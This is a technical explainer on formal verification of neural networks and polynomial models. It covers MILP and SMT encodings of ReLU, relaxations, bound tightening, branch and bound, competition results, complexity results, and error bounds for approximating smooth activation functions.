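The usual MILP encoding, known as *big-M*, gives each unstable neuron a variable q that must be 0 or 1. It also uses a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the neuron's sum z:

```
a ≥ z
a ≥ 0
a ≤ z − l·(1 − q)
a ≤ u·q
```

If q = 1, the first and third lines force a = z, and the second requires z ≥ 0. If q = 0, the second and fourth lines force a = 0, and the first requires z ≤ 0. In each case, the remaining inequality holds because z lies between l and u. For the first neuron of the small network, l = −1 and u = 2, so the last two lines become a1 ≤ z1 + 1 − q1 and a1 ≤ 2·q1.

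The bounds must be correct. If u is set to 1 for this neuron, a1 cannot exceed 1, and no assignment with x1 = 1, x2 = 0 satisfies the constraints, since the neuron's sum there is 2. The solver then returns unsat for the query y > 2, although the network outputs 2.5 on that input. Bounds that are too wide do not cause such errors, but they can make the solver much slower.

### The linear relaxation

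A MILP solver usually starts by letting q take any value between 0 and 1. This *linear relaxation* leaves a linear program, an optimisation problem with only linear constraints and no whole-number variables, which solvers handle quickly. For the first neuron, a1 ≤ 2·q1 means that q1 is at least a1/2, and a1 ≤ z1 + 1 − q1 means that q1 is at most z1 + 1 − a1. A suitable q1 exists only if a1/2 ≤ z1 + 1 − a1, which simplifies to:

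```
a1 ≤ 2·(z1 + 1)/3
```

In general, the upper limit is u(z − l)/(u − l). Together with a1 ≥ 0 and a1 ≥ z1, this limit encloses the graph of ReLU in a triangle. The relaxation allows every output the neuron can produce, but also some it cannot. For example, at z1 = 0 the neuron outputs 0, but the relaxation allows anything up to 2/3. A counterexample found using the relaxation may therefore be spurious.

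The relaxation alone rules out y > 2.6. Its upper limit on a1 is highest at z1 = 2, where it is 2, so y is at most 2.5. The relaxation cannot prove that y never exceeds 2x1 + 0.5, although this is true. At x1 = x2 = 0, it allows a1 = 2/3 and hence y = 7/6, above the limit of 0.5. A case split proves the property. In the active case y = 2x1 − x2 + 0.5, and in the inactive case y = 0.5. Neither exceeds 2x1 + 0.5, because the inputs are never negative.

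With wide bounds such as l = −100 and u = 100, the relaxation allows a1 up to (z1 + 100)/2, so y could be as large as 51.5. The formula is still exact when q1 is 0 or 1, but the solver now has to split even to prove that y stays below 2.6. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) replaces both bounds with a single constant, the larger of |l| and |u|. For the first neuron this constant is 2, and the relaxation allows a1 = 1 at z1 = 0 instead of 2/3. Keeping l and u separate gives a tighter formula without adding variables or constraints.

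An even tighter formulation uses the inputs as well as the sum. The inequality a1 ≤ 2·x1 holds for every allowed input and excludes the spurious point at x1 = x2 = 0. With it, the relaxation is enough to prove y ≤ 2x1 + 0.5 without a split. Inequalities added in this way are called *cutting planes*. A neuron can have up to one for each subset of its inputs, so a solver adds only those that exclude its current relaxed solution.

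### Tightening the bounds

First-layer bounds are easy to compute exactly because the inputs vary independently. In later layers, the simplest method is interval arithmetic, which combines the extreme values of each term as if the terms also varied independently. Suppose a later neuron has the sum a1 − 2x1. Since a1 can be 2 and x1 can be 0, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2. Maximising the same sum over the linear relaxation gives 2/3. The true maximum is 0, so the neuron always outputs zero and needs no case split, but only the exact calculation shows this.

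More accurate bounds take longer to compute. Interval arithmetic takes one pass through the network, the relaxation requires solving linear programs for every neuron, and exact bounds require solving MILPs. The faster methods are often enough. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* gives an example with four hidden neurons. A quick approximation bounds one neuron's input sum between −0.16 and 0.9. Linear programming raises the lower bound to 0, so the neuron is always active, and the number of activation patterns drops from 16 to 8.

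A neuron that is unstable over the whole input range may be stable on part of it. Assuming that one neuron is active restricts the inputs, which can make other neurons stable. VeriStable, a tool by Duong and colleagues, therefore checks for newly stable neurons as it searches. It also explores several branches in parallel. It solved 12 times as many problems as its predecessor, NeuralSAT, although the parallel search and other improvements contributed to the gain.

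The property being checked can also imply bounds. In the small network, y > 2 implies a1 > 1.5, and a neuron with a positive output is active, so the query removes the only case split. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes similar deductions. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, its sum is also at most 5, even if the previous limit was 7.

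### Delaying the splits: Reluplex and Marabou

If the formula has an "or" for each of n neurons, a general SMT solver may have to solve up to 2ⁿ linear problems. Katz and colleagues observed that this worst case occurs in practice, so the plain encoding works only for very small networks. Even the specialised tools of the time handled only networks about the size of a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

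Their solver, Reluplex, splits only when it has to. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex assigns a value to every variable so that all equations hold. Some values may violate their bounds at first, and the algorithm repairs them one at a time. Reluplex also allows a neuron's output to differ from the ReLU of its sum for a while, and repairs this in the same way. If the query asks whether y can reach 2.1 in the small network, a run could go like this:

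1. With both inputs and a1 at 0, y is 0.5, which is too low.
2. Raising a1 to 1.6 gives y = 2.1, but z1 is still 0, so a1 is not the ReLU of z1.
3. Raising x1 to 0.8 gives z1 = 1.6. Every constraint now holds, so the answer is sat, with x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.

In this run, Reluplex never had to guess whether the neuron was active. If repairs to a neuron keep failing, Reluplex splits on it and tries both the active and inactive cases. Katz and colleagues found that the search could ignore many neurons, which made it smaller by an order of magnitude or more. They proved, for example, that the ACAS Xu networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had handled.

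Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, computes bounds on all neurons before the search begins. This settles easy problems immediately, but hard ones still require many splits. Xu and colleagues tested it on handwritten-digit classifiers with 250 to 1,800 neurons, checking whether small changes to an image could alter the predicted digit. For each network, Marabou solved between 31 and 52 of the 100 problems within 2,000 seconds per problem.

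### Branch and bound

Branch and bound treats the query as an optimisation problem. To prove that y never exceeds 2x1 + 0.5, it must show that the maximum of a1 − 2x1 is at most 0. The relaxation gives an upper bound of 2/3, which is inconclusive, so the method splits on the first neuron and bounds each branch separately. The maximum is 0 in both branches, which completes the proof. If a branch still had a positive bound, the method would split it again on another neuron. For networks with few inputs, it can also cut the input range into smaller boxes, which tightens the bounds of all neurons at once.

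On large networks, solving a linear program for every branch takes too long. The fastest tools instead replace each ReLU with a linear bound and work backward from the output to the inputs. For the small network, this takes three lines:

```
y  ≤  2/3·z1 + 7/6               (upper limit on a1, plus 0.5)
   =  4/3·x1 − 2/3·x2 + 7/6      (since z1 = 2·x1 − x2)
   ≤  2.5                        (since x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ 0)
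```

In a large network, these steps are matrix multiplications, which graphics processors can do for many branches at once. When the calculation needs a lower limit on a neuron's output, it can use a ≥ 0, a ≥ z or any line between them. The tool α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of these lines to tighten the final bound. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes and uses a MILP formulation for smaller networks.

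Some solvers use failed branches to rule out others. When a combination of active and inactive neurons leads to a contradiction, the solver looks for the smallest part of the combination that already causes it. In a three-neuron example by Li and Li, a branch fails with the first two neurons inactive, but the first being inactive is enough to cause the contradiction. This excludes half of all patterns. Li and Li also reuse these contradictions on compressed versions of the network, made by rounding its weights or removing neurons. Their tool checks whether each contradiction still holds in the compressed network, and can skip the corresponding branches if it does.

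### Why some networks are hard for every method

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed answer is easy to check because only a linear program remains once the activation pattern is known. They proved hardness by translating 3-SAT into a network, much as the proof for tree ensembles translates it into an ensemble.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test networks by Edoardo Manino that carry out such a translation with one hidden layer. Each true/false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. One way to encode the clause "a or not b or c" is the neuron ReLU(b − a − c). For inputs of 0 and 1, it outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons' outputs,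 so it reaches 1 exactly when every clause is true.

This alone isn't enough, because setting every input to 0.5 gives a sum of −0.5 in this neuron, so the clause would count as true, as would every other clause. The network needs a second output that penalises values between 0 and 1. For each input x, the expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The query requires the first output to be at least 1 and the sum of these penalties to be at most 0. An input that meets both conditions exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. For v variables and c clauses, the network has only c + 2v neurons.

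### Saving zero-one variables with absolute values

The standard MILP encoding uses one zero-one variable for every unstable neuron. Xu and colleagues reduce this number by rewriting ReLU(z) as (z + |z|)/2. When a solver minimises an expression in which |z| has a positive coefficient, a variable t with t ≥ z and t ≥ −z can replace |z|. A smaller t always improves the result, so t equals |z| at the minimum and the problem stays linear. If the coefficient is negative, a larger t improves the result, so the encoding needs a zero-one variable to keep t equal to |z|. For maximisation, positive coefficients need the zero-one variable and negative ones do not.

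The rule applies to the last hidden layer, whose outputs go straight into the expression that the solver optimises. In the small network, a1 has a positive weight, so the constraints a1 ≥ z1 and a1 ≥ 0 are enough to minimise y, and the minimum is 0.5. Maximising y also requires q1, because without it a1 could grow without limit. The second neuron has a negative weight, so if it were unstable, it would need a zero-one variable when minimising y but not when maximising it. In that case, computing both the minimum and the maximum would take four zero-one variables in the standard encoding and two in SART.

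The reduction by half is therefore a total over two problems, finding the lower bound and the upper bound of the same quantity, because each neuron in the last hidden layer needs its variable in only one of them. The saving on a single problem depends on the signs of the weights into the output. Proving that y never exceeds 2.6 requires only the maximum, where the small network's one unstable neuron keeps its variable, so SART saves nothing. If all weights into the output were negative, SART would save every variable in the last hidden layer.

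The question must also set a single limit on one linear expression, such as "can y be 0.4 or less?" Without q1, the formula's y may be too high but never too low, so if it is 0.4 or less, the network's real output is too. This reasoning fails for "can y equal 1 at x1 = x2 = 0?" The two remaining constraints allow a1 = 0.5 and hence y = 1, although the network outputs 0.5. Checking that an image classifier keeps its answer meets the requirement, because one can minimise the correct class's lead over each other class separately.

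SART saves nothing in the middle layers, where the outputs enter further equations. Xu and colleagues present a theorem that no complete method can use fewer variables unless P = NP. This is too strong, because an encoding with half as many variables would still leave exponentially many combinations and so would not conflict with P ≠ NP. There is also an exception when all weights after the first layer are positive. Raising any neuron's output can then never lower y, so the constraints a ≥ z and a ≥ 0 are sufficient in every layer to minimise y, and the problem needs no zero-one variables. Ordinary networks have weights of both signs, so this exception rarely helps.

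The saving still matters for the whole network because big-M constraints need a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. A solver can compute these bounds one layer at a time. Finding the two bounds for a neuron is a pair of problems in which the layer before it is the last hidden layer, so SART halves that layer's variables.

Xu and colleagues tested the encoding on ten combinations of network and data, with 100 images each and a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. The average solving time fell by 10.0% to 34.4% when problems that timed out were excluded, and by 1.8% to 23.5% when they were included. Both of the largest reductions were on a network with six layers of 80 neurons that classifies small colour photographs, where the average excluding timeouts fell from 635 to 416 seconds. On the largest network, with nine layers of 200 neurons, 78 of the 100 problems still timed out.

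Better bounds made a larger difference than the choice of encoding. LayerABS, the full tool by Xu and colleagues, first computes approximate bounds for all layers, then encodes only the last two layers exactly, encoding the whole network only if that fails. For a network with nine layers of 100 neurons, the standard encoding took 1,255 seconds on average. The LayerABS approach reduced this to 472 seconds with the standard encoding and 459 seconds with SART.

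Xu and colleagues also conclude that networks are easiest to verify when positive and negative weights are balanced. If the last hidden layer has ten unstable neurons, five with positive weights and five with negative, at most 2⁵ + 2⁵ = 64 combinations remain over the two problems, compared with 2,048 in the standard encoding. A check that needs only one of the bounds, though, is easiest when all weights have the same favourable sign. The researchers have not tested whether balanced networks are easier to verify in practice.

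### Network sizes in the verification competitions

Since 2020, an annual competition has compared verification tools on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. Ladner and colleagues report these results for 2026:

| Network | Parameters | Problems solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 300 neurons | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
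| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts are regression models, and their properties include monotonicity and output limits for given input ranges. The ACAS Xu problems have become routine. Some originally took days or never finished, but in 2026 three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The 2025 competition also included ACAS Xu and VGG16.

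A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has 138 million parameters, but its 18 problems allow only limited changes to a given image, in some cases to a single pixel. When the inputs hardly vary, most neurons are likely to be stable. In contrast, LayerABS ran out of time on 13 of 100 problems for a digit classifier with 250 neurons, where every pixel could vary. For the Relusplitter problems, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen rewrite a network into another that computes the same function but has more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

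SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry by Konstantin Kaulen, searches for counterexamples and then tries to prove the property with linear bounds alone, without case splits. On the regular problems, it proved 544 properties, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. This comparison understates what the bounds can do, because the organisers of some problem sets had removed cases that similar methods solve easily. A set of 60 problems from networks trained to be easier to verify was still difficult, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them.

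Second place went to vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created with the AI coding tool Claude Code in two months.

Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Wrong proofs caused by bugs or rounding can also go unnoticed, because the organisers reject a proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

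Isac and colleagues address this by having the solver produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. The proof records the tree of case splits, and for every branch it gives a list of multipliers that turn the linear constraints into an obvious contradiction. A result from linear algebra, the Farkas lemma, guarantees that such a list exists whenever the constraints cannot all hold. For the query y > 2.6 in the small network, the multipliers are:

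```
1    ×   a1 ≤ 2/3·z1 + 2/3
2/3  ×   z1 = 2·x1 − x2
4/3  ×   x1 ≤ 1
2/3  ×   −x2 ≤ 0
```

Adding these lines cancels z1, x1 and x2 and leaves a1 ≤ 2. Then y is at most 2.5, which contradicts the query. Checking this takes only multiplication and addition, although finding the multipliers takes a solver. Proofs for larger networks can become very large because the solver also records every bound it deduces. Isac and colleagues remove the deductions that the final contradiction doesn't use. This made the proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the problem set, and cut the checking time by 30% to 88%, but the solver took 7% to 20% longer.

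## Polynomial models and smooth activation functions as nonlinear formulas

The formulas for trees and ReLU networks only ever multiply a variable by a constant. A polynomial model also multiplies inputs by each other, which puts its formula in nonlinear real arithmetic. In every other respect it is the simplest model formula, because it consists of a single equation without any "or":

```
y = 1 + 3x − 2x²
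```

The equation is exact if it uses the model's exact coefficients. A computer using the common 64-bit format stores the coefficient 0.1 as 3602879701896397/36028797018963968, which differs from 1/10 in the eighteenth decimal place. Every number in this format is a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of two, so the formula can include each coefficient as an exact fraction. Rounding the coefficients to four decimals would make the formula easier to read, but it would then describe a slightly different model.

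The equation can have many terms. With two inputs a and b, a polynomial of degree 2 has up to six: 1, a, b, a², ab and b². In general, each term of a degree-d polynomial is a product of d factors, each either an input or the number 1. For n inputs this gives up to C(n + d, d) terms, the number of ways to choose d things from n + d. Eight inputs give up to 45 terms at degree 2 and 165 at degree 3, and 20 inputs give up to 231 and 1,771. Even the longest of these formulas is short compared with that of a large ensemble, although a low-degree polynomial may fit the data less well.

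The property being checked can introduce products of variables even if the model has none. A sample specification by Brauße and colleagues contains the assertion that (y2³ + p2)/2 exceeds 6, where y2 is an output and p2 a setting. The query therefore includes a cube whatever kind of model predicts y2.

### A bound on a quadratic

Suppose that x lies between 0 and 1 in the model above, and the property is that y never exceeds 2.2. The query is:

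```
0 ≤ x ≤ 1   and   y = 1 + 3x − 2x²   and   y > 2.2
```

Substituting the equation into the last part gives 2x² − 3x + 1.2 < 0, or 2(x − 0.75)² + 0.075 < 0. A square is never negative, so the solver returns unsat. If the limit is 2 instead of 2.2, the condition becomes 2(x − 0.75)² − 0.125 < 0, which holds for every x strictly between 0.5 and 1. The solver then returns sat, for instance with x = 0.75 and y = 2.125.

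The model outputs 1 and 2 at the two ends of the range, but checking only the ends doesn't prove that y never exceeds 2, because a polynomial can peak in between. That check would be enough for a linear model, whose maximum always lies at an end.

### Why a short formula can be hard

In a paper published in 1951, Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement built from sums, products and comparisons of real numbers, as Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) recount in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*. A complete method for polynomial models therefore exists, but it can take a long time because 3-SAT problems can be encoded as questions about these models, as they can for trees and ReLU networks.

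Deciding whether even a single polynomial model can output zero is NP-hard, because any 3-SAT problem can be turned into this question. Each true/false variable becomes an input, and the expression a(1 − a) is zero only if a is 0 or 1. The clause "a or not b or c" becomes (1 − a)·b·(1 − c), which for inputs of 0 and 1 is zero exactly when the clause is true. Squaring all these expressions and adding them gives one polynomial of degree 6 that is never negative and can equal zero exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. Each clause contributes at most 27 terms, so the polynomial stays short.

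Similar tricks turn any query into one equation. The inequality p ≥ 0 becomes p = s² with a new variable s, and the pair p = 0 and q = 0 becomes p² + q² = 0. *How Hard Is Continuous Clustering?* (2026) states that, in general, any combination of polynomial equations and inequalities reduces to asking whether one polynomial has a real root. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that reduce to this question ∃ℝ.

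Problems in ∃ℝ can be harder than 3-SAT because their solutions may have no short description. A proposed solution to a 3-SAT problem is a list of zeros and ones, which anyone can check quickly. For the quadratic above, the query y = 2.1 has the irrational solutions x = (3 ± √0.2)/4. *Beyond Bits* (2026), an introduction to computation over the real numbers, gives irrational coordinates as an example of a solution that a small number of bits cannot describe. Solutions can also contain enormous numbers. The equations x1 = 2, x2 = x1², x3 = x2² and so on up to x31 fit in a few lines, but the last number has more than a billion binary digits.

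The standard complete method, *cylindrical algebraic decomposition*, removes the variables one at a time. For example, the constraint x² + z² < 1 describes the inside of a circle. For a given x, the equation x² + z² = 1 has two solutions in z if x lies between −1 and 1, one if x is −1 or 1, and none otherwise. The sign of 1 − x², which does not contain z, distinguishes these cases. The roots of this expression divide the x-axis into two points and three intervals. Above these five pieces, from left to right, the circle divides the z-direction into 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 parts, which makes 13 cells. The sign of x² + z² − 1 is constant within each cell, so testing one point per cell is enough to answer any question about the constraint.

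With several polynomials, removing a variable also produces a new polynomial for each pair, which shows where their roots meet. The number of polynomials can roughly square at each step, and their degrees grow in a similar way. Ten polynomials can become about 10¹⁶ after four steps. The computation time is *doubly exponential* in the number of variables, which means that the exponent itself grows exponentially. The method can usually handle a model with two inputs, but one with eight can be infeasible even though its equation has only 45 terms.

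Deciding whether a solution exists doesn't require a map of all the cells. Singly exponential algorithms have existed since the late 1980s, although general-purpose solvers do not use them. Polynomial memory is also enough, which places ∃ℝ inside PSPACE. In autumn 2026, AI systems lowered this upper bound. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) presents a proof, written almost entirely by ChatGPT, that ∃ℝ lies in the counting hierarchy. This class starts from problems that ask whether more than half of an exponentially long list of candidates pass a test, and it allows a fixed number of such questions to be nested inside each other. OpenAI published a very similar proof on October 6.

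Meiburg's proof turns the constraints into one polynomial that is never negative and is zero exactly at the solutions. Adding a tiny multiple of each variable's sixth power leaves at most 5ⁿ points where the slope is zero in every direction, for n variables. The constraints have a solution exactly when one of these points is real and has a low enough value. A counting machine can check this without writing down the exponentially long numbers involved. Both proofs also cover questions with a fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for all", such as whether some setting keeps y above 3 for all inputs. Neither proof gives a faster solver, and the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

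### What solvers do in practice

Many solvers first try to get by with linear arithmetic. They replace each product by a new variable and add facts about the product only when an answer violates them. For the quadratic, let w stand for x², so that the query becomes linear: y = 1 + 3x − 2w and y > 2.2. The useful facts here are tangents. Since (x − c)² is never negative, x² is at least 2cx − c² for any number c. A run could go like this:

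| Round | Linear solver's answer | y | True x² | Fact added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 1, w = 0 | 4 | 1 | w ≥ 2x − 1 |
| 2 | x = 0.5, w = 0 | 2.5 | 0.25 | w ≥ x − 0.25 |
| 3 | x = 0.75, w = 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.5625 | w ≥ 1.5x − 0.5625 |
| 4 | none | | | |

The last fact gives y ≤ 1 + 3x − 3x + 1.125 = 2.125, so y > 2.2 is impossible. Every added fact is true of x², so the unsat answer is a valid proof. But the method is incomplete. The query y > 2.125 is also unsatisfiable, but only the tangent at exactly x = 0.75 proves it. A solver that never tries this value keeps adding tangents forever.

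Z3, a widely used SMT solver, has a complete procedure that applies the decomposition only where needed. It assigns values to the variables one at a time. With the circle constraint, it might start with x = 2, for which no z works. It then excludes every x from 1 upwards, not just 2, by analyzing how x² + z² − 1 depends on z and finding the root at x = 1. With good choices, it can finish after exploring a small part of the space. In the worst case, the running time is still doubly exponential, and the solver times out.

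### Whole-number inputs

Some inputs are counts or categories. SMLP, the tool by Brauße and colleagues, accepts integers and finite sets of values as well as real numbers. Its sample specification has an integer input between −1 and 1 and an integer setting between 3 and 7, which gives 15 combinations. Fixing one combination leaves a polynomial in only the real variables. Each further integer input multiplies the number of combinations, so ten integer inputs with five values each would have almost ten million.

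As with the zero-one variables for ReLU neurons, a solver can first drop the requirement that the inputs be whole numbers. If the result is unsat, it also holds for whole-number inputs. If it is sat, the solver has more work to do, because the solution may use a fractional input. For example, the quadratic exceeds 2 at x = 0.75, but if x can only be 0 or 1, its outputs are 1 and 2, so the property "y is at most 2" holds.

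Tarski's guarantee does not hold when integer variables are unbounded. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has an integer solution. Real arithmetic is easier because real numbers fill the gaps between integers, so roots appear and vanish in a regular way. The problem becomes decidable again if every integer input has a finite range, as it nearly always does in engineering models.

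### Sigmoid, tanh and softmax

Many networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, and tanh does the same from −1 to 1. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The formula for a sigmoid neuron with sum z and output a needs one extra variable:

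```
e = exp(−z)   and   a·(1 + e) = 1
```

The second equation is polynomial, but no polynomial formula can express the first, because the exponential grows faster than any function such a formula can define.

The formula can often avoid the exponential in the output layer. The sigmoid rises with z, so a probability above 50% is equivalent to z > 0, and the solver doesn't need to handle the sigmoid itself. For a softmax over two classes, the first class has a probability above 90% exactly when its score is ahead by more than ln 9, about 2.1972. This number is irrational, but proving a lead of 2.198 is enough to guarantee the 90%. With three classes, a probability limit involves a sum of two exponentials and can't be simplified in this way, although comparing the scores still shows which class comes first. The exponentials in the hidden layers remain.

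Tarski asked in the same paper whether his result extends to real arithmetic with the exponential function. According to Berarducci and Gallinaro, Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in 1996 that it does if *Schanuel's conjecture* is true. The conjecture is that for any n real numbers, none of which is a sum of rational multiples of the others, at least n of those numbers and their exponentials satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients, either alone or together.

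Schanuel's conjecture matters for deciding whether an exponential expression is exactly zero. A computer can calculate the expression to any number of digits. If it is not zero, enough digits will eventually show this, but if it is exactly zero, the calculation never ends. Roughly speaking, the conjecture implies that such an expression equals zero only when there is an algebraic reason, and an algorithm can recognise those cases.

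The question is still open. In a version dated June 2026, Berarducci and Gallinaro still assume the conjecture for their new proof of decidability, and they note that decidability is equivalent to a weak form of it. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) also treats decidability as a conjecture. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a selection from the large collection of AI proofs that OpenAI released in October, has no entry for decidability among its logic results.

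The obstacle comes from exact real numbers. Programs that run networks use numbers with a fixed number of bits, which makes verification decidable for any activation function. In *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) prove this for networks that take whole graphs as inputs. Most verification tools for smooth networks keep exact real numbers and approximate the activation function.

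### Replacing the curve with line segments

Cut the range of z into pieces of width h and connect the points on the curve at the cuts with straight lines. Each piece becomes one linear case, so every neuron gets a case split with as many alternatives as there are segments. For tanh between 0.5 and 1, where the curve rises from 0.4621 to 0.7616, the case is:

```
0.5 ≤ z ≤ 1   and   a = 0.4621 + 0.599·(z − 0.5)
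```

At a point z in a segment from p to q, the gap between the curve and the line is (z − p)(q − z)/2 times the absolute value of the second derivative somewhere in the segment. The product (z − p)(q − z) is largest in the middle, where it equals h²/4 for a segment of length h. The gap is therefore at most h²/8 times the largest absolute value of the second derivative in the segment.

If straight segments join points on a smooth activation function's curve spaced h apart, the error is at most h²/8 times the largest absolute value of the function's second derivative. That value is below 0.77 for tanh and 0.0963 for the sigmoid, so at h = 0.5 the error is at most about 0.024 for tanh and 0.003 for the sigmoid. The tanh error nearly reaches its bound at z = 0.75, where the segment gives 0.612 and tanh gives 0.635, a gap of 0.023. Rounding the segments' end points to four decimals adds at most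 0.00005. Halving h divides the bound by four and doubles the number of segments.

Sixteen segments of width 0.5 cover the range from −4 to 4, and constants can replace the function outside it. Replacing tanh by 1 above z = 4 causes an error of less than 0.0007. The sigmoid is only 0.982 at z = 4, so the same replacement is off by 0.018, six times the error of the segments. Extending the segments to the range from −6 to 6 brings the error outside them below 0.003 as well, but takes eight more segments. If bounds on z show that it always stays between −4 and 4, neither the constants nor the extra segments are needed.

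The resulting formula is exact, but for a different network. A small model with one tanh neuron and a direct connection from the input to the output shows what can go wrong:

```
y = tanh(x) − 0.6·x,   0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1
```

With the segment above in place of tanh, y is 0.1621 at x = 0.5 and falls slightly along the line, so the solver returns unsat for the query y > 0.17. This proof does not hold for the real model, which outputs 0.185 at x = 0.75, and the solver's answer gives no sign of the error. Using more segments would make such mistakes rarer, but ruling them out requires including the error limit in the proof. Here the limit is 0.0241, so we can prove that the real model stays below 0.19 by proving that the replacement stays below 0.1659, which it does.

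### Enclosing the curve

One can also put the error limit into the formula itself. Instead of fixing a on the line, the constraint lets it take any value within a strip around the line:

```
0.4621 + 0.599·(z − 0.5) − 0.0242  ≤  a  ≤  0.4621 + 0.599·(z − 0.5) + 0.0242
```

The strip extends slightly more than 0.0241 on each side to allow for rounding, so an unsat answer also holds for the real network, as with the triangle around ReLU. For the small model, the query y > 0.19 is unsat because the strip limits y to about 0.186.

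The query y > 0.17 now returns sat. The solver may return x = 0.5 with a = 0.486 and y = 0.186, which is a false counterexample because the real model outputs 0.162 at x = 0.5. It may also return x = 0.75, where the real model does exceed 0.17. After a false counterexample, the tool can split the segment in two and repeat the query with narrower strips. If the true maximum is just below the limit, this can take many rounds.

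The curve's shape allows a narrower strip without making the formula larger. For positive z, tanh bends downwards, so it lies below its tangents and, between any two of its points, above the line joining them. Taking that line as the lower limit and the tangent at z = 0.75 as the upper limit gives a strip about 0.024 high, half the height of the previous one. The boxes that Pulina and Tacchella used in 2010 need no slopes, but a box around the same piece of curve must reach from 0.462 to 0.762. That is about twelve times the height of the strip, so matching its precision would take many more boxes.

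Branch-and-bound tools such as α,β-CROWN treat a smooth neuron much as they treat ReLU, starting with a single strip over its whole range.

### How errors grow through the layers

An error in one neuron's output becomes an error in the sums of the next layer, multiplied by the weights. Let ε be the largest error of the replacement itself, W the largest total of absolute weights into any neuron, and s the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. If the outputs of one layer are off by at most E, the sums in the next are off by at most W·E. The activation function turns this into at most s·W·E, and the replacement adds another ε:

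```
error of next layer  ≤  s·W·(error of this layer) + ε
```

For three hidden layers of tanh neurons with ε = 0.024 and W = 3, the error limits for the layers are 0.024, 0.096 and 0.312. An output neuron that adds up the last layer with weights totalling 3 can then be off by 0.94, which is too much for most purposes. With sigmoids, ε = 0.003 and the same weights, the limits are 0.003, 0.0053 and 0.0069, and the output is off by at most 0.021. The product s·W is 3 for the tanh network and 0.75 for the sigmoid network. If s·W is below 1, old errors shrink from layer to layer, and the accumulated error in any hidden layer never exceeds ε/(1 − s·W), however deep the network is. If s·W is above 1, the limit grows exponentially with depth.

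To guarantee an output error of 0.01 in the tanh network, ε has to be 39 times smaller than 0.01. That takes about 155 segments per neuron between −4 and 4, compared with 16 before.

These limits assume that all errors have the worst possible signs and that every weight total equals the largest one. With strips in the formula, the solver uses the actual weights, so errors with opposite signs can partly cancel. It also accounts for each strip being narrow only around the values that the neuron's sum can take. The resulting limits are often much tighter than those calculated by hand, but the solver has to do more work.

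### Deciding up to a tolerance

A *delta-decision procedure* leaves the exponential in the formula and instead relaxes the solver's answer. Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke introduced such procedures in 2012, and the solver dReal implements them. The user chooses a small positive number δ and gives every variable a finite range. The solver always stops with one of two answers:

- **unsat**: this answer is exact and has the same meaning as before.
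- **delta-sat**: some assignment makes a weakened version of the formula true. The weakened version allows every equation and inequality to miss by up to δ.

The query y > 0.186 for the small model looks like this before and after the weakening:

```
exact:      y = tanh(x) − 0.6·x              and   y > 0.186
weakened:   |y − tanh(x) + 0.6·x| ≤ δ        and   y > 0.186 − δ
```

The true maximum of y is about 0.1852, so no input satisfies the exact query. With δ = 0.01, the weakened query requires only y > 0.176, which x = 0.75 satisfies. The solver may therefore answer delta-sat even though the property holds, or it may answer unsat, which is also correct. With δ = 0.0001, the weakened query has no solution either, so the solver must answer unsat.

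A delta-sat answer means that the property fails or comes within the tolerance of failing. It does not establish that the property fails, even approximately, for any input in use. To confirm a counterexample, the user has to run the model on the input that the solver returns. If it is a false alarm, the user can reduce δ and try again. But if a limit exactly equals the model's maximum, the weakened query has a solution for every δ, and the solver may answer delta-sat each time. The tolerance avoids the open question about the exponential function because only these borderline cases require an exact test for zero.

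dReal reaches its answers by cutting the ranges into boxes. For each box, it computes limits on every expression and discards the box if some constraint cannot hold there. In the small model, a box from x to x + w gives tanh(x + w) − 0.6·x as an upper limit on y, which exceeds the largest true value by at most 0.6·w. To rule out y > 0.186, boxes near the peak have to be narrower than about 0.0014. Some 360 boxes of this width cover the whole range from 0.5 to 1, which is quick work. With ten inputs, equally fine boxes in every direction would number 360¹⁰, so the solver depends on discarding large boxes early.

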